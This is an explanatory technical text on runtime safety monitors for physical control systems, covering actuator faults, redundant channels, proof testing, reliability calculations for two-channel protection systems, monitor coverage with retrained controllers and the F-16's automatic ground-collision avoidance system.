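The car in the earlier example approached a wall at 20 m/s with brakes that could slow it at 6 m/s², and its monitor switched at 42.5 metres. Suppose a leak cuts the braking to 3 m/s² and the monitor does not know. It switches at 42.5 metres as before:

- Distance left after the 0.3-second delay: 42.5 − 6.1 = 36.4 m
- Speed when the brakes bite: 20.9 m/s
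- Distance needed to stop from that speed: 20.9²/(2 × 3) = 72.8 m
- Speed at the wall: √(20.9² − 2 × 3 × 36.4) = 14.8 m/s, or 53 km/h

The correct switching distance is now 6.1 + 72.8, or 78.9 metres, almost twice the old one.

The leak has shrunk the safe set. Ignoring the delay, a car at 20 m/s with healthy brakes is safe at any distance above 33.3 metres from the wall, but with the weakened brakes it needs 66.7 metres. If the leak begins when the car is 60 metres away, the car immediately becomes unsafe, even though its position and speed have not changed at that moment. Even if the monitor detected the leak at once and the brakes responded instantly, the car would hit the wall at 6.3 m/s, the lowest impact speed any controller could achieve with those brakes.

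Protection against such a fault has to be in place before it happens. The monitor could assume the weaker brakes on every approach and switch at 78.9 metres, but a healthy car would then brake far too early. Alternatively, the car could drive more slowly. At 14.2 m/s (51 km/h), it could stop with half its braking even if the monitor did not switch until 42.5 metres.

### Weakened, stuck and adversarial actuators

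A weakened actuator responds to the controller's commands, but with less force. *Joint-Health-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control Under Actuator Degradation* (2026) gives each robot joint a health value between 0 and 1, which multiplies the command. The car's leaking brakes would have a health of 0.5. A neural network estimates these values from the robot's recent commands and observations, and passes the estimates to the controller.

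Partial actuator weakness can be hard to measure. *Real-time Estimator of Actuator Control and Health (REACH)* (2026) reports nine trials on a swimming robot with three actuators. The method recognised complete failures well, but its estimates for partly or fully working actuators were somewhat inaccurate. If a monitor estimated the braking at 4 m/s² when the true value was 3, it would switch too late, at 60.7 metres instead of 78.9.

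A stuck actuator keeps producing the same output whatever the controller commands. If the car's accelerator sticks at 3 m/s² and the brakes can still supply 6 m/s², half the braking force goes to cancelling the engine. The car then slows at only 3 m/s², so the switching distance is again 78.9 metres. Once the software has identified a stuck actuator, it can plan for a constant force.

An adversarial actuator can produce any output in its range and change it at any moment, whether because of an attack or a malfunction. In 2021, a software failure fired the thrusters of the Nauka module after it had docked with the International Space Station. According to Bouvier and Ornik (2022), in *Resilience of Linear Systems to Partial Loss of Control Authority*, the station lost control of its orientation for 45 minutes. Other thrusters pushed against Nauka's until the module ran out of fuel.

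### What the remaining actuators can still reach

Bouvier and Ornik ask whether the working actuators can still bring a system to its target no matter what the lost ones do. Suppose a craft moves along a straight line and has three thrusters, each able to push with up to 1 newton in either direction. If one goes out of control, the other two can produce 2 newtons together, but they must reserve 1 to cancel it, which leaves 1 newton for steering. If the craft had only two thrusters, the remaining one could cancel the faulty one but would have no force left to correct the craft's course.

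For a general machine, the control left over is the set

Z = {z in BU such that z − Cw is in BU for every w in W}

Here BU contains every push the working actuators can produce, W is the set of outputs the lost actuators might produce, and Cw is the push that output w produces. For systems with linear equations, Otomar Hájek proved that the working actuators can bring the machine to rest at a chosen point if and only if an imaginary machine limited to the pushes in Z could get there.

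Bouvier and Ornik derive a test from this. If Z allows some push in every direction, the machine can return to rest from any starting state if and only if its natural motion has no part that grows exponentially. Their model of a fighter jet fails this test because the jet is unstable. The jet may still recover from small disturbances, so they also compared the strength of its controls. If one actuator was lost, the others could overpower it unless it was one of the two that steer the engine's thrust. The model is valid only near one speed and altitude.

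Losing an actuator also slows recovery. In a heating example, cooling three offices to their target temperature normally took 42.5 seconds. When a worker opened and closed a door and a window in the worst possible way, it took 110.5 seconds, or 2.6 times as long. A monitor whose fallback slowed down this much would have to switch to it much earlier.

These results solve only part of the monitoring problem. They assume that sensors measure the output of every actuator in real time, including the faulty ones. Reaching a target is also easier than following a set path to it, as *Delayed resilient trajectory tracking after partial loss of control authority over actuators* (2023) points out. A monitor exists to guarantee that the system avoids dangerous places along the way, a problem Bouvier and Ornik leave to future work.

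*Finite-time Reachability for Constrained, Partially Uncontrolled Nonlinear Systems* (Padmanabhan and Ornik, 2026) extends the approach to machines with nonlinear equations. The method divides the available time into intervals, each half as long as the one before, and corrects the remaining error in each. The proof requires working actuators that can push every state variable directly. The car doesn't meet this requirement, because its brakes change its speed directly but its distance only indirectly. Padmanabhan and Ornik tested the method on a simulated fighter jet and describe the conditions in their proof as conservative.

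### Redundant actuators and springs

A second actuator can replace a failed one, but the right arrangement depends on whether safety requires the system to stop or to keep running. A press can have two switches in series between the motor and its power supply, each with its own control circuit. If one welds shut, the other still cuts the power. A checking circuit then confirms that both switches opened and blocks a restart if one did not. The second switch also causes more needless stops, because a fault that opens either switch halts the press.

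An aircraft needs parallel actuators so that any one of them can move the control surface. A dead actuator is then harmless, but a jammed one can hold the surface still unless the others can overpower or disconnect it.

One event can also disable every redundant copy of a system. In 1989, the tail engine of a DC-10 airliner, United Airlines Flight 232, broke apart over Iowa and cut the lines of all three hydraulic systems. The pilots could no longer move the control surfaces, but they kept some control by varying the thrust of the two remaining engines, which did not depend on the hydraulics. The aircraft crashed on landing at Sioux City, but more than 180 of the 296 people on board survived. A fourth hydraulic system routed through the same part of the tail might have failed with the other three.

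A spring can supply the last fallback without electricity or software. In a truck with air brakes, air pressure holds springs back, and the springs apply the brakes if the pressure is lost. Many nuclear reactors use gravity instead. Electromagnets hold up the control rods, which drop into the core when the power fails. Such devices need a single position that is always safe, which an aircraft's rudder doesn't have. A valve that supplies heating fluid to a chemical reactor should usually close when it loses power, while one that supplies cooling water should open. Springs and rods can jam, so they need testing.

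### Testing for hidden faults

A shutdown valve may stay open for a year without anyone needing to close it. If it seizes during that time, the plant keeps running normally, so nobody notices. Engineers therefore run proof tests, in which they operate the complete safety function to check that it works.

Fully closing the valve usually stops production, so operators often add partial-stroke tests, which move the valve just far enough to show that it has not seized. If a full test once a year finds every fault, a fault that begins at a random time stays hidden for six months on average. Adding a monthly partial test that can find 70 per cent of faults reduces that average to 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 6, or about 2.2 months, which also lowers the chance that the valve fails when it is needed.

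A partial test cannot show that the valve closes completely or holds back the flow once closed. It can also shut the plant down by accident. Some tests use a mechanical stop to prevent this, but the valve cannot close fully in an emergency while the stop is in place.

The car has the same problem with its brakes. A light tap that slows it at 1 m/s² proves that the brakes respond, but not that they can reach 6 m/s². Hard braking would prove that, but only for that stretch of road, and it would alarm the passengers and the driver behind.

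### A drone that loses a rotor

If software detects a fault soon enough, it can update its model of the machine and recalculate what is safe. Zhou, Wang and colleagues built such a system for a 1.15-kilogram drone with four rotors (*Rotor-Failure-Aware Quadrotors Flight in Unknown Environments*, 2025). When one rotor fails, the opposite one has to slow almost to a stop to keep the drone level. That leaves roughly the thrust of two rotors, and the drone spins.

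The software reports a motor failure when the motor's measured speed falls to 20% of the commanded speed. A motor that has lost its propeller can still turn at the right speed, so the software infers the missing thrust from the drone's motion, which takes longer. Once it detects a failure, the software sets that rotor's maximum thrust to zero in the flight controller's model. The path planner also lowers its acceleration limit so that it does not plan turns the damaged drone cannot make.

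In one real test, a person jammed a propeller with a wooden stick while the drone hovered at 1 metre. The motor slowed to 1,528 revolutions per minute against a command of 10,185 (the paper swaps the two labels). The software detected the failure within 27 milliseconds. The drone dropped to 0.45 metres, then climbed back to 1 metre while spinning almost twice a second. Because it fell 0.55 metres before recovering, a drone hovering at half a metre would have hit the ground.

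In simulated take-offs, Zhou and colleagues' system detected rotor failures in 0.02 seconds and the drone kept flying. An alternative detector took about 0.19 seconds, and the drone crashed. Both used the same type of flight controller, so the extra delay is the likely cause. The team also simulated 20 flights per method along a figure-of-eight path at 2 m/s. Both methods detected every propeller loss, but Zhou and colleagues' system succeeded in 90 per cent of the flights and the alternative in 60 per cent. Both succeeded every time when the drone was hovering.

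The real drone also flew through a forest at 0.8 m/s with a failed rotor, passing through gaps less than a metre wide. These flights are good evidence that a drone can keep operating at reduced capability after a rotor fails, but there are too few of them to estimate a failure rate. The system does not handle the loss of two rotors, and Zhou and colleagues warn that strong wind could degrade its control.

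### Barrier functions that allow for faults

A safety filter can account for actuator faults as long as a safe command still exists. *Robust Safety Filtering for Input-Constrained Underactuated Linear Systems* (2026) shows how narrow the margin can be. In a simulated stress test, two controllers without the full filter failed in all 16 variations, while the filter kept the machine within its position and pitch limits in all of them. At one moment, the filter needed a torque of at least 1.173 newton-metres and the motor could supply no more than 1.18, so a motor 1 per cent weaker would have had no safe command.

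Designers can treat small actuator errors as an unknown disturbance of limited size added to each command. *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) explains that the guarantee then generally covers a somewhat larger set than the original safe set, so the system may stray a little outside the original. Designers can allow for this by placing the original set further inside the real limits.

An actuator under an attacker's control needs stronger measures. *Control barrier function based attack-recovery with provable guarantees* (Garg, Sanfelice and Cardenas, 2022) divides the actuators into vulnerable ones, which an attacker might control, and secure ones. The detector monitors how fast the system approaches the boundary of the safe set and raises an alarm if the approach is too fast for the remaining distance. A recovery controller then uses only the secure actuators.

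Garg and colleagues prove that the detector never misses an attack that would push the system out of the safe set, although it can raise false alarms and ignores attacks too weak to do so. Recovery is guaranteed only if the secure actuators can counter every possible output of the vulnerable ones near the boundary. The car meets this condition if its accelerator is vulnerable and its brakes are secure, as long as the monitor assumes only 3 m/s² of braking. If the brakes are vulnerable, the car has no secure way to stop. They tested the method on a simulated quadrotor with an attack on its motors.

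A monitor could use the same idea to detect the car's leak. Under full braking, the car's safety margin h, the distance left after it stops, should stay constant. With half-strength brakes at 20 m/s, h falls by 10 metres every second, which the monitor could detect within a few readings. But this evidence appears only once the car is braking hard, and if the monitor doesn't start braking until 42.5 metres, it is too late to stop.

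### When sensors and actuators fail together

If the monitor commands 6 m/s² of braking and the measured speed falls at only 3 m/s², either the brakes or the speed sensor could be at fault. *Safety Under State Uncertainty* notes that an error in the estimated state changes the command the controller computes, so a bad sensor has the same effect as a bad actuator.

Two faults can mask each other. Suppose the brakes slow the car at 3 m/s² instead of 6, while the speed reading falls twice as fast as the real speed. Two seconds after braking from 20 m/s, the car is travelling at 14 m/s but the sensor shows 8, as it would if both were working. Ice could cause something close to this, because it both weakens the braking and makes the wheel sensors read too low.

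A distance sensor would expose the problem, since the car has covered 34 metres instead of the expected 28. But the mismatch could mean either that the distance sensor alone is wrong or that the brakes and the speed sensor have both failed. A monitor that assumes at most one fault will reject the distance sensor, the only correct source it has. It will then calculate that the car can stop in 5.3 metres when it needs 32.7.

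An accelerometer would agree with the distance sensor, but the two explanations would then be tied, since each requires two faults. Another independent measurement, such as speed from satellite navigation, would break the tie if no more than two parts can fail. Sensor voting uses the same counting argument, but here the actuators are also among the parts that may be faulty.

The alternative is to allow for both kinds of fault in advance, which makes the switching distance much longer. With the earlier sensor errors of 1 m/s and 2 metres, it was 48.4 metres. Allowing for half-strength brakes as well raises it to 88.4 metres. That is 3.6 metres more than the two separate allowances added together, because an underestimated speed adds more stopping distance when the brakes are weak.

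The monitor does not always need to identify which part has failed. If stopping is safe, full braking is the right response whatever explains the car's readings. A drone that must stay between a floor and a ceiling may have no such response. If one altimeter shows it sinking through the floor and the other shows it rising through the ceiling, it must climb or descend depending on which altimeter is correct. *Fault Tolerant Neural Control Barrier Functions for Robotic Systems* (2024) describes a filter that searches for a command that is safe under every suspected pattern of sensor faults, and acknowledges that such a command may not exist.

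## How much confidence a monitor adds

A monitor's guarantee depends on assumptions about its sensors, actuators, computer and model. To decide whether a system is safe enough, engineers have to estimate how often those assumptions fail. They usually combine failure probabilities for separate parts, and can easily multiply probabilities that should not be multiplied.

### Failure on demand and integrity levels

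A demand is an event that requires a protection system to act, such as a reactor overheating. The probability of failure on demand is the chance that the system does not act correctly when one occurs. If a shutdown valve is fully tested every year, a seizure goes unnoticed for six months on average. A valve that seizes once in 100 years is therefore stuck about 0.5 per cent of the time, so its probability of failure on demand is about 0.005.

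IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, and IEC 61511, its counterpart for the process industries, define four safety integrity levels (SILs):

| Level | Probability of failure on demand |
|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 |

The valve's figure falls in the range for safety integrity level (SIL) 2. Each level also sets requirements for design and testing, because a calculation from hardware failure rates leaves out design errors. For systems that act continuously, IEC 61508 limits dangerous failures per hour instead.

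The accident rate is the rate of demands multiplied by the probability of failure on demand. If a car's primary controller creates a danger once in 1,000 hours, and the monitor and fallback fail on one such danger in 1,000, the car crashes once in a million hours. This calculation is valid only if the monitor and fallback's failure probability applies to the dangers that this particular controller creates.

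### Why two failure probabilities cannot simply be multiplied

Suppose a reactor has two shutdown channels, either of which can stop it alone, and each fails on one demand in 1,000. If the failures were independent, both channels would fail together on one demand in a million. But suppose 5 per cent of each channel's failures have a cause that disables both, such as a fault in a shared power supply. These common-cause failures alone would disable both channels on 5 demands in 100,000 (0.05 × 0.001), which is 50 times the rate if all failures were independent. The other failures would coincide less than once in a million demands, so eliminating them would lower the chance of losing both channels by only about 2 per cent.

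Software channels can fail together even if they share no parts, because some demands are harder to handle than others. Suppose one demand in 100 is hard, and each channel fails on a tenth of the hard demands and on none of the others. Each channel then fails on one demand in 1,000. If their failures were independent, both would fail on one demand in a million. Instead, both fail with probability 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 10,000, which is 100 times as often. This happens even if separate teams wrote the programs without communicating.

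Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, give the general formula for two such channels, A and B:

P(both fail) = PFD_A × PFD_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

PFD is a channel's probability of failure on demand, and θ is its chance of failing on a particular demand. The covariance, Cov, measures how strongly demands that are hard for one channel tend to be hard for the other. In the example it is 0.000099, so it accounts for almost the whole result. Engineers rarely know the covariance and cannot easily estimate it.

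Experiments have repeatedly shown that separately written programs can't be assumed to fail independently. Littlewood and Rushby still accept that a second channel can help, and in the example it cuts failures to a tenth. But it is hard to work out how much it helps a particular system.

### A channel that may be perfect

Their solution grew out of the safety assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, in the early 1990s. Its primary protection system had about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody could plausibly claim that it was free of faults. Regulators required it to fail on no more than one demand in 1,000. Either the primary or the secondary system could shut down the reactor, but the secondary system was hard-wired and so much simpler that it might contain no design faults.

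Littlewood and Rushby call a channel perfect if no design fault will ever make it fail in a way that matters for safety, however long it operates. They then argue as follows:

1. The pair fails only if both channels fail.
2. The simple channel can fail only if it is imperfect.
3. In the worst case, an imperfect simple channel fails on every demand where the complex channel fails.
4. The chance that the pair fails is therefore at most the chance that the complex channel fails and the simple channel is imperfect.
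5. Whether the simple channel is imperfect was settled when engineers built it, so it does not depend on which demand arrives. The two probabilities can therefore be multiplied.

The result is

P(both fail) ≤ p_A × p_B

where p_A is the probability that the complex channel fails on a demand, and p_B is the probability that the simple channel is imperfect. With p_A at 0.001 and p_B at 0.01, the limit is 0.00001, or one failure in 100,000 demands.

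The product would not be valid if 0.01 were the simple channel's probability of failure on demand. Its failures might then include every demand on which the complex channel fails, and the pair would fail once in 1,000 demands, as often as the complex channel alone. The product is valid when 0.01 is the probability that the simple channel is imperfect, because step 3 has already allowed for that overlap. As a result, an imperfect channel adds nothing to the calculated reliability, even if it would fail only once in a million demands.

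The limit also needs careful interpretation when many plants use the same design, because a design fault in the simple channel would be in every copy. There is a 99 per cent chance that no plant will suffer a double failure from design faults, and a 1 per cent chance that every plant has a pair of channels that may fail together once in 1,000 demands. The average across these two cases is one in 100,000, although no plant has that failure rate.

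### Doubts that affect both channels

The argument treats p_A and p_B as known, but assessors can only estimate them, and one discovery can change both estimates. For example, if the complex channel fails a test, assessors may suspect that the developers misunderstood the hazard and so become less confident in the simple channel too.

Suppose assessors think it equally likely that the developers understood the hazard well or badly. If they understood it well, p_A is 0.0002 and p_B is 0.002. If they understood it badly, the values are 0.0018 and 0.018. The averages are still 0.001 and 0.01, but the average of the two products is 0.0000164, 64 per cent more than the product of the averages.

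Littlewood and Rushby handle this by setting aside a probability C that something common to both channels, such as a misunderstood requirement, defeats them together. The limit becomes

C + (1 − C) × p_A × p_B

They suggest 0.00001 for C, which matches the limit that British nuclear guidance recommends for claims about common-cause faults. With the earlier numbers, the total is about 0.00002. If engineers improved both p_A and p_B to 0.0001, the product would fall to one in 100 million, but the total would still be about 0.00001 because C alone is that large.

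A different method does not assume that the two beliefs are independent. Assessors multiply the two bounds on failure probability and add their doubts about each bound. If they are 95 per cent confident that p_A is below 0.0001 and 90 per cent confident that p_B is below 0.0001, they can be at least 85 per cent confident that the pair fails less than once in 100 million demands. The method does not limit how often the pair fails in the remaining 15 per cent of cases, so it does not give an overall probability of failure.

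### What testing and proof contribute

Engineers can estimate p_A by testing. If the complex channel handles about 3,000 demands without a failure, they can be 95 per cent confident that it fails on fewer than one demand in 1,000. The test demands must be representative of those in service, and the testers must be able to recognise a wrong response. Littlewood and Rushby consider such tests feasible for values of p_A down to about 0.0001.

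Evidence of perfection is harder to quantify. Suppose assessors start with a 10 per cent belief that the simple channel is imperfect, and assume that an imperfect one would fail once in 1,000 demands. After 3,000 successful tests, the probability of imperfection falls to about 0.5 per cent. If they instead assume one failure in a million demands, the same tests leave the probability at almost 10 per cent.

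A very rare fault may hardly matter in practice, so *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2017) replaces perfection with "quasi-perfection", a failure probability so small that it is practically equivalent to perfection.

*Conservative claims for the probability of perfection of a software-based system* proposes using the operating experience of earlier, similar systems as evidence. The method needs many of them. Even 50 earlier products from the same process, all proved perfect, would show with 95 per cent confidence only that the process turns out imperfect ones less than 6 per cent of the time. Real records are weaker evidence, since a product that has not failed yet may still contain a fault.

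A mathematical proof that the monitor's code meets its specification also lowers the probability of imperfection, but not to zero. Suppose assessors put the chance of a coding error at 3 per cent, of a wrong specification at 1 per cent and of an error in the proof tools at 0.1 per cent. A proof removes most of the 3 per cent and leaves about 1.1 per cent. Proving the same specification again with another tool would barely change the total, because most of the remaining doubt is about the specification itself. The proof does not cover hardware faults such as a worn brake or a faulty sensor, so engineers have to count these separately.

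Littlewood and Rushby consider probabilities of imperfection between 0.01 and 0.0001 credible for thoroughly verified channels. They acknowledge that the idea was new and that nobody had experience of assigning such numbers. The figures are therefore expert judgements about the evidence rather than failure rates measured in service.

### Unwanted interventions

A reactor's two channels both wait for a demand, while a monitor watches a controller that is always active. For this case, Littlewood and Rushby derive one limit for missed detections and another for false alarms:

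missed failures per hour ≤ M₁ + F × P₁

false alarms per hour ≤ M₂ + F₂ × P₂

F is the rate at which the primary controller breaks a safety rule, and P₁ is the probability that the monitor is imperfect at detecting these violations. P₂ is the probability that the monitor is prone to false alarms, and F₂ is the rate of false alarms if it is. M₁ and M₂ cover parts that the controller and monitor share, such as sensors.

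If the controller breaks a rule once in 10,000 hours and P₁ is 0.001, the product is one missed failure in 10 million hours. If a shared sensor also causes one missed failure in a million hours, the total is 11 in 10 million hours, and improving the monitor's code would hardly lower it. These limits cover only detection, and a Simplex system also needs its switch and fallback to work.

False alarms need their own limit because they can cause accidents. Suppose the monitor makes the car brake needlessly once in 100 hours, and one such stop in 10,000 leads to a collision from behind. That is one collision per million hours, ten times the rate from missed detections, which is one per 10 million hours. Reducing missed detections further would not make this car much safer, especially if it also caused more needless braking.

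Trying to avoid false alarms can disable a useful warning. On 8 February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London lost power because their tanks had run dry, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers controlled the fuel pumps, and the one rated healthier sent the commands. A fault in that computer kept its commands from reaching the pumps. A separate device detected the low fuel, but the aircraft's warning computer ignored it unless both fuel computers had failed.

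Littlewood and Rushby think this rule was probably meant to prevent false alarms, since the fuel computers had more sensor data. They suggest monitoring how the fuel is distributed among the tanks instead. This would have revealed the problem much earlier, and probably without many false alarms.

On American Airlines Flight 903 in 1997, a monitor met its specification and still made the situation worse. It treated a roll rate above 40 degrees per second as evidence of a failed data connection, because such a rate was assumed to be physically implausible. The aircraft had stalled and was actually rolling that fast, so the monitor triggered a reset that blanked the pilots' main instruments while they were trying to recover.

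Even a perfect monitor would have done this, because the specification was a poor test for a failed connection. How well a monitored condition matches the real danger varies from case to case, so Littlewood and Rushby measure it as a reliability rather than including it in the probability of perfection.

### Coverage belongs to a particular controller

A monitor's coverage is the share of dangers it handles successfully. This share is an average over the dangers that the primary controller creates, so a figure measured with one controller may not hold for another.

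Suppose a monitor prevents 90 per cent of crashes into large obstacles and 10 per cent of crashes into small ones. Without the monitor, the old controller would cause 80 crashes into large obstacles and 20 into small ones over some period. The monitor prevents 74 of these 100 crashes, so 26 happen. Over the same period, a retrained controller would cause only 10 crashes into large obstacles but 30 into small ones. The monitor prevents 12 of these 40 crashes, so 28 happen. The retrained controller is much safer alone, but it crashes slightly more often than the old one when both are monitored, because the share of crashes the monitor prevents has fallen from 74 per cent to 30.

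The car became less safe because the retrained controller caused more of the crashes that the monitor handles badly. If retraining had only removed crashes, coverage could still have fallen, but the car could not have become less safe.

In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) looked for this effect in the CARLA driving simulator. They saved a neural-network controller at five stages of its training and tested each version in 2,400 scenarios, which combined 150 routes, four traffic levels and four random variations. The monitor used LiDAR without machine learning and braked when it detected an imminent collision.

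The team ran each scenario once without the monitor. If the car crashed, they replayed the same run and let the monitor brake during the last two seconds, to see whether it would have prevented the crash. The table compares version 2 of the controller with version 5, which was the safest without a monitor.

| Traffic | Crashes per km without the monitor, version 2 → 5 | Coverage, version 2 → 5 | Crashes per km with the monitor, version 2 → 5 |
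|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 0.50 → 0.29 | 76% → 57% | 0.120 → 0.125 |
| Twice the pedestrians | 0.48 → 0.32 | 73% → 54% | 0.130 → 0.147 |
| Twice the vehicles | 0.69 → 0.51 | 75% → 60% | 0.173 → 0.204 |
| Twice both | 0.74 → 0.55 | 74% → 60% | 0.192 → 0.220 |

Without the monitor, version 5 was safer than version 2 in all four conditions, but with the monitor it crashed more often. An engineer who measured coverage with version 2 and assumed the same coverage for version 5 would have predicted an average of 0.107 crashes per kilometre over the four conditions, 39 per cent below the actual figure of 0.174.

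The smallest difference, in light traffic, could be due to chance, and Terrosi and colleagues report no confidence intervals. Without a monitor, the cars crashed every one to three and a half kilometres, far more often than any real product. The experiment therefore shows that the effect can occur but not how common it is. The monitor did make every version safer, but the test design did not allow its false alarms to cause crashes.

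It also raised false alarms in 0.4 to 1 per cent of safe moments. The simulator ran at ten steps per second. If each step counts as a moment, as the definition suggests, a rate of 0.5 per cent means one false alarm every 20 seconds on average, though the alarms may have come in bursts.

Terrosi and colleagues conclude that developers need to test the controller and the monitor together after every change to the controller. A monitor was supposed to let developers change the controller freely, so this requirement removes much of its convenience. The Simplex proof avoids the problem within its own model because it holds for any sequence of commands. But a new controller can still change how often the proof's assumptions fail, for example by driving faster on icy roads.

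*Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) tries to limit the risk for every controller at once. It counts a failure whenever the monitor would accept a command that is not viable, whether or not the controller chooses it, so the result does not depend on how the controller chooses commands.

This is much stricter than average coverage. If the risks of individual checks add up, a monitor that checks ten times a second needs a risk below about 3 in 10 billion per check to stay under one failure in 100,000 hours. The method also assumes that the design-stage safety case fails with at most a stated probability, whichever controller is in use, and engineers would still have to justify that number.

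### Monitors with random errors

Engineers can measure a monitor's error rates directly, but small tests leave wide uncertainty. In *Taming Silent Failures* (2025), a monitor for a driving neural network detected 29 of 31 failures and raised no false alarms in 100 ordinary runs. The paper calculates that the false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3.6 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence, which would mean up to 36 false alarms a year for a car that makes 1,000 trips. By the same method, the true detection rate could be as low as 79 per cent, compared with 93.5 per cent in the test. The two missed failures still went undetected, although the paper attributes them to a gap in the specification and does not count them as monitor failures.

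The rates also apply only to conditions like those in the test. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) includes this in its limit on the chance of a missed detection:

P(missed detection) ≤ δ + 1/(n + 1) + TV

Here δ is the error rate the designers chose to tolerate, and n is the number of recorded examples they used to set the alarm threshold. TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between any event's probability in the recorded conditions and its probability in the real ones. If δ is 0.05 and n is 99, the limit is 6 per cent when the two sets of conditions match and 26 per cent when TV is 0.2. More recordings of the old conditions would reduce only the 1 per cent that comes from n. A retrained controller can increase TV by taking the system into different situations, much as it reduced coverage in the driving experiment.

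Even a low false-alarm rate per check can mean frequent alarms, as the driving experiment showed. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) therefore limits the chance of any false alarm across all checks. Its monitor tests whether a quantity that should fall on average, a random counterpart of the Lyapunov function, actually does. The guarantee covers only false alarms, and the evidence that the monitor detects real violations comes from experiments.

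How much repeated checks reduce missed detections depends on whether the misses are independent. If a monitor misses an obstacle on 1 per cent of checks and the misses are independent, it will miss the obstacle three times in a row only once in a million cases. But if it misses the obstacle because the surface is too dark for the LiDAR, it will probably miss it every time. Engineers therefore need to know the miss rate per obstacle as well as per check.

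Detection delays matter as much as missed detections. Suppose a car approaches a wall at 20 m/s, with 0.3 seconds allowed for the brakes to take effect. If detection takes another 0.1 seconds while the car accelerates at its maximum rate, the car hits the wall at about 6 m/s. The average delay is not enough to calculate the risk, because the longest delays cause the crashes.

According to Al-Eryani, a 2026 paper by Kaczmarek combines these measurements. It treats the monitor as a sensor with random errors, described by its missed-detection rate, its false-alarm rate and the distribution of its detection delays. Kaczmarek uses these to derive a limit on the probability of failure over a stated period.

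Even a small risk accumulates over a longer period. As a simplified example, suppose the primary controller creates a danger once in 1,000 hours, and the monitor misses 1 per cent of dangers and detects another 2 per cent too late. The chance of an accident is then about 0.3 per cent over 100 hours and 3 per cent over 1,000. These figures assume that the measured rates stay the same in service, which is unreasonable when an attacker can choose the measurements.

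## What operation has shown

Service records can supply the failure rates these calculations need, but only if someone counts a monitor's failures as carefully as its successes. Published records rarely include both. The best-documented monitor that takes control from a person is the F-16's automatic ground-collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS). According to Air Force Magazine, the US Air Force began fitting it to the fleet in September 2014 and credited it with saving two pilots within four months.

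### The May 2016 rescue

Hobbs and colleagues describe a student F-16 pilot who lost consciousness in May 2016 while turning at nearly 9 g above the Arizona desert. His jet fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor, watching from another aircraft, radioed "two recover" as the jet passed 12,500, 11,000 and 9,000 feet. At about the third call, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) rolled the wings level and pulled the nose up. The jet recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

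The recovery began at 8,760 feet and 652 knots, according to Fighter Sweep. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, the pilot regained consciousness during the manoeuvre and pulled harder, so the system did not fly the whole recovery alone. *Auto-GCAS Saves Unconscious F-16 Pilot* (Jackman, 2016) reports that this was the fourth confirmed rescue.

### When the F-16 pulls up

Auto GCAS works like the simulation checks described earlier, with the pilot as the primary controller. *F-16 collision-avoidance system could save lives* (Doby, 2014) explains that the software uses the aircraft's position and velocity and a stored terrain map to predict whether the aircraft is about to hit the ground. If so, it starts the roll and a 5 g pull at the last moment.

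A simplified calculation gives an idea of how much height the pull needs. If the speed v stays constant, an aircraft diving at an angle γ loses this much height before it is level:

height lost = (v²/g) × ln((n − cos γ)/(n − 1))

Here g is the acceleration due to gravity, ln is the natural logarithm and n is the strength of the pull in g. At 652 knots (335 m/s), a 5 g pull out of a 50-degree dive uses about 980 metres of altitude. If the aircraft first spends one second rolling, it loses another 257 metres, for a total of about 1,240 metres (4,060 feet). The real software also has to allow for changes in speed and the shape of the ground ahead.

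The designers of the F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system ranked its three requirements in this order: do no harm, do not interfere with the pilot's task, and prevent collisions. Preventing collisions comes last because F-16 pilots routinely dive at targets and fly close to hills, where a needless pull-up could spoil an attack or carry the aircraft into the path of another.

To meet the second requirement, the designers had to define when a recovery starts too early. They measured the time between the start of a recovery and the last moment at which it would still work. Based on a flight study of how late pilots were willing to start their own recoveries, they counted any recovery that starts with more than 1.5 seconds left as a nuisance. In the 50-degree dive, starting 1.5 seconds earlier would mean pulling up 385 metres higher.

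The first requirement also means that the system must not act on bad data. It compares and tests its inputs, and withholds the automatic recovery if these integrity checks fail. This avoids a violent manoeuvre based on a false altitude, but leaves the pilot unprotected until the data are good again. In NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026), Huang Yang-te, a former F-16 instructor in Taiwan, warns that the system cannot act if the aircraft's mission computer has failed, because it takes its data from that computer.

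This ranking suits a monitor whose primary controller is usually a competent pilot. It would be a poor choice for an untrusted autopilot, because a data fault would remove the only protection against the autopilot.

### Tests before and during service

According to Air Combat Command, flight tests of Auto GCAS ended in 2010 after 103 flights and 1,670 automatic pull-ups without a failure. These tests are much better evidence of the fallback's reliability than a dozen rescues. But the testers chose the dives, so the results do not give the failure rate in the situations where pilots later got into trouble.

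Operational use has also revealed problems that the tests missed. Air Force Magazine's *Fruits of Labor* reports that the squadron that tested the system kept testing fixes for problems found in the field. For the F-35 version, NAVAIR's *Auto-GCAS team integrates life-saving system on F-35, wins Collier trophy* describes a low flight over West Virginia in June 2019 to check for false collision warnings. Such flights measure interference with the pilot, which is not included in a list of rescues.

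### How many pilots it has saved

NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) reports that Tal Galaor, the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli division, said in December 2026 that the automatic ground collision avoidance system had saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. That is a manufacturer's figure. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives an undated count of 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. Air Education and Training Command's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (May 2026) describes upgrades to the system but gives no newer total.

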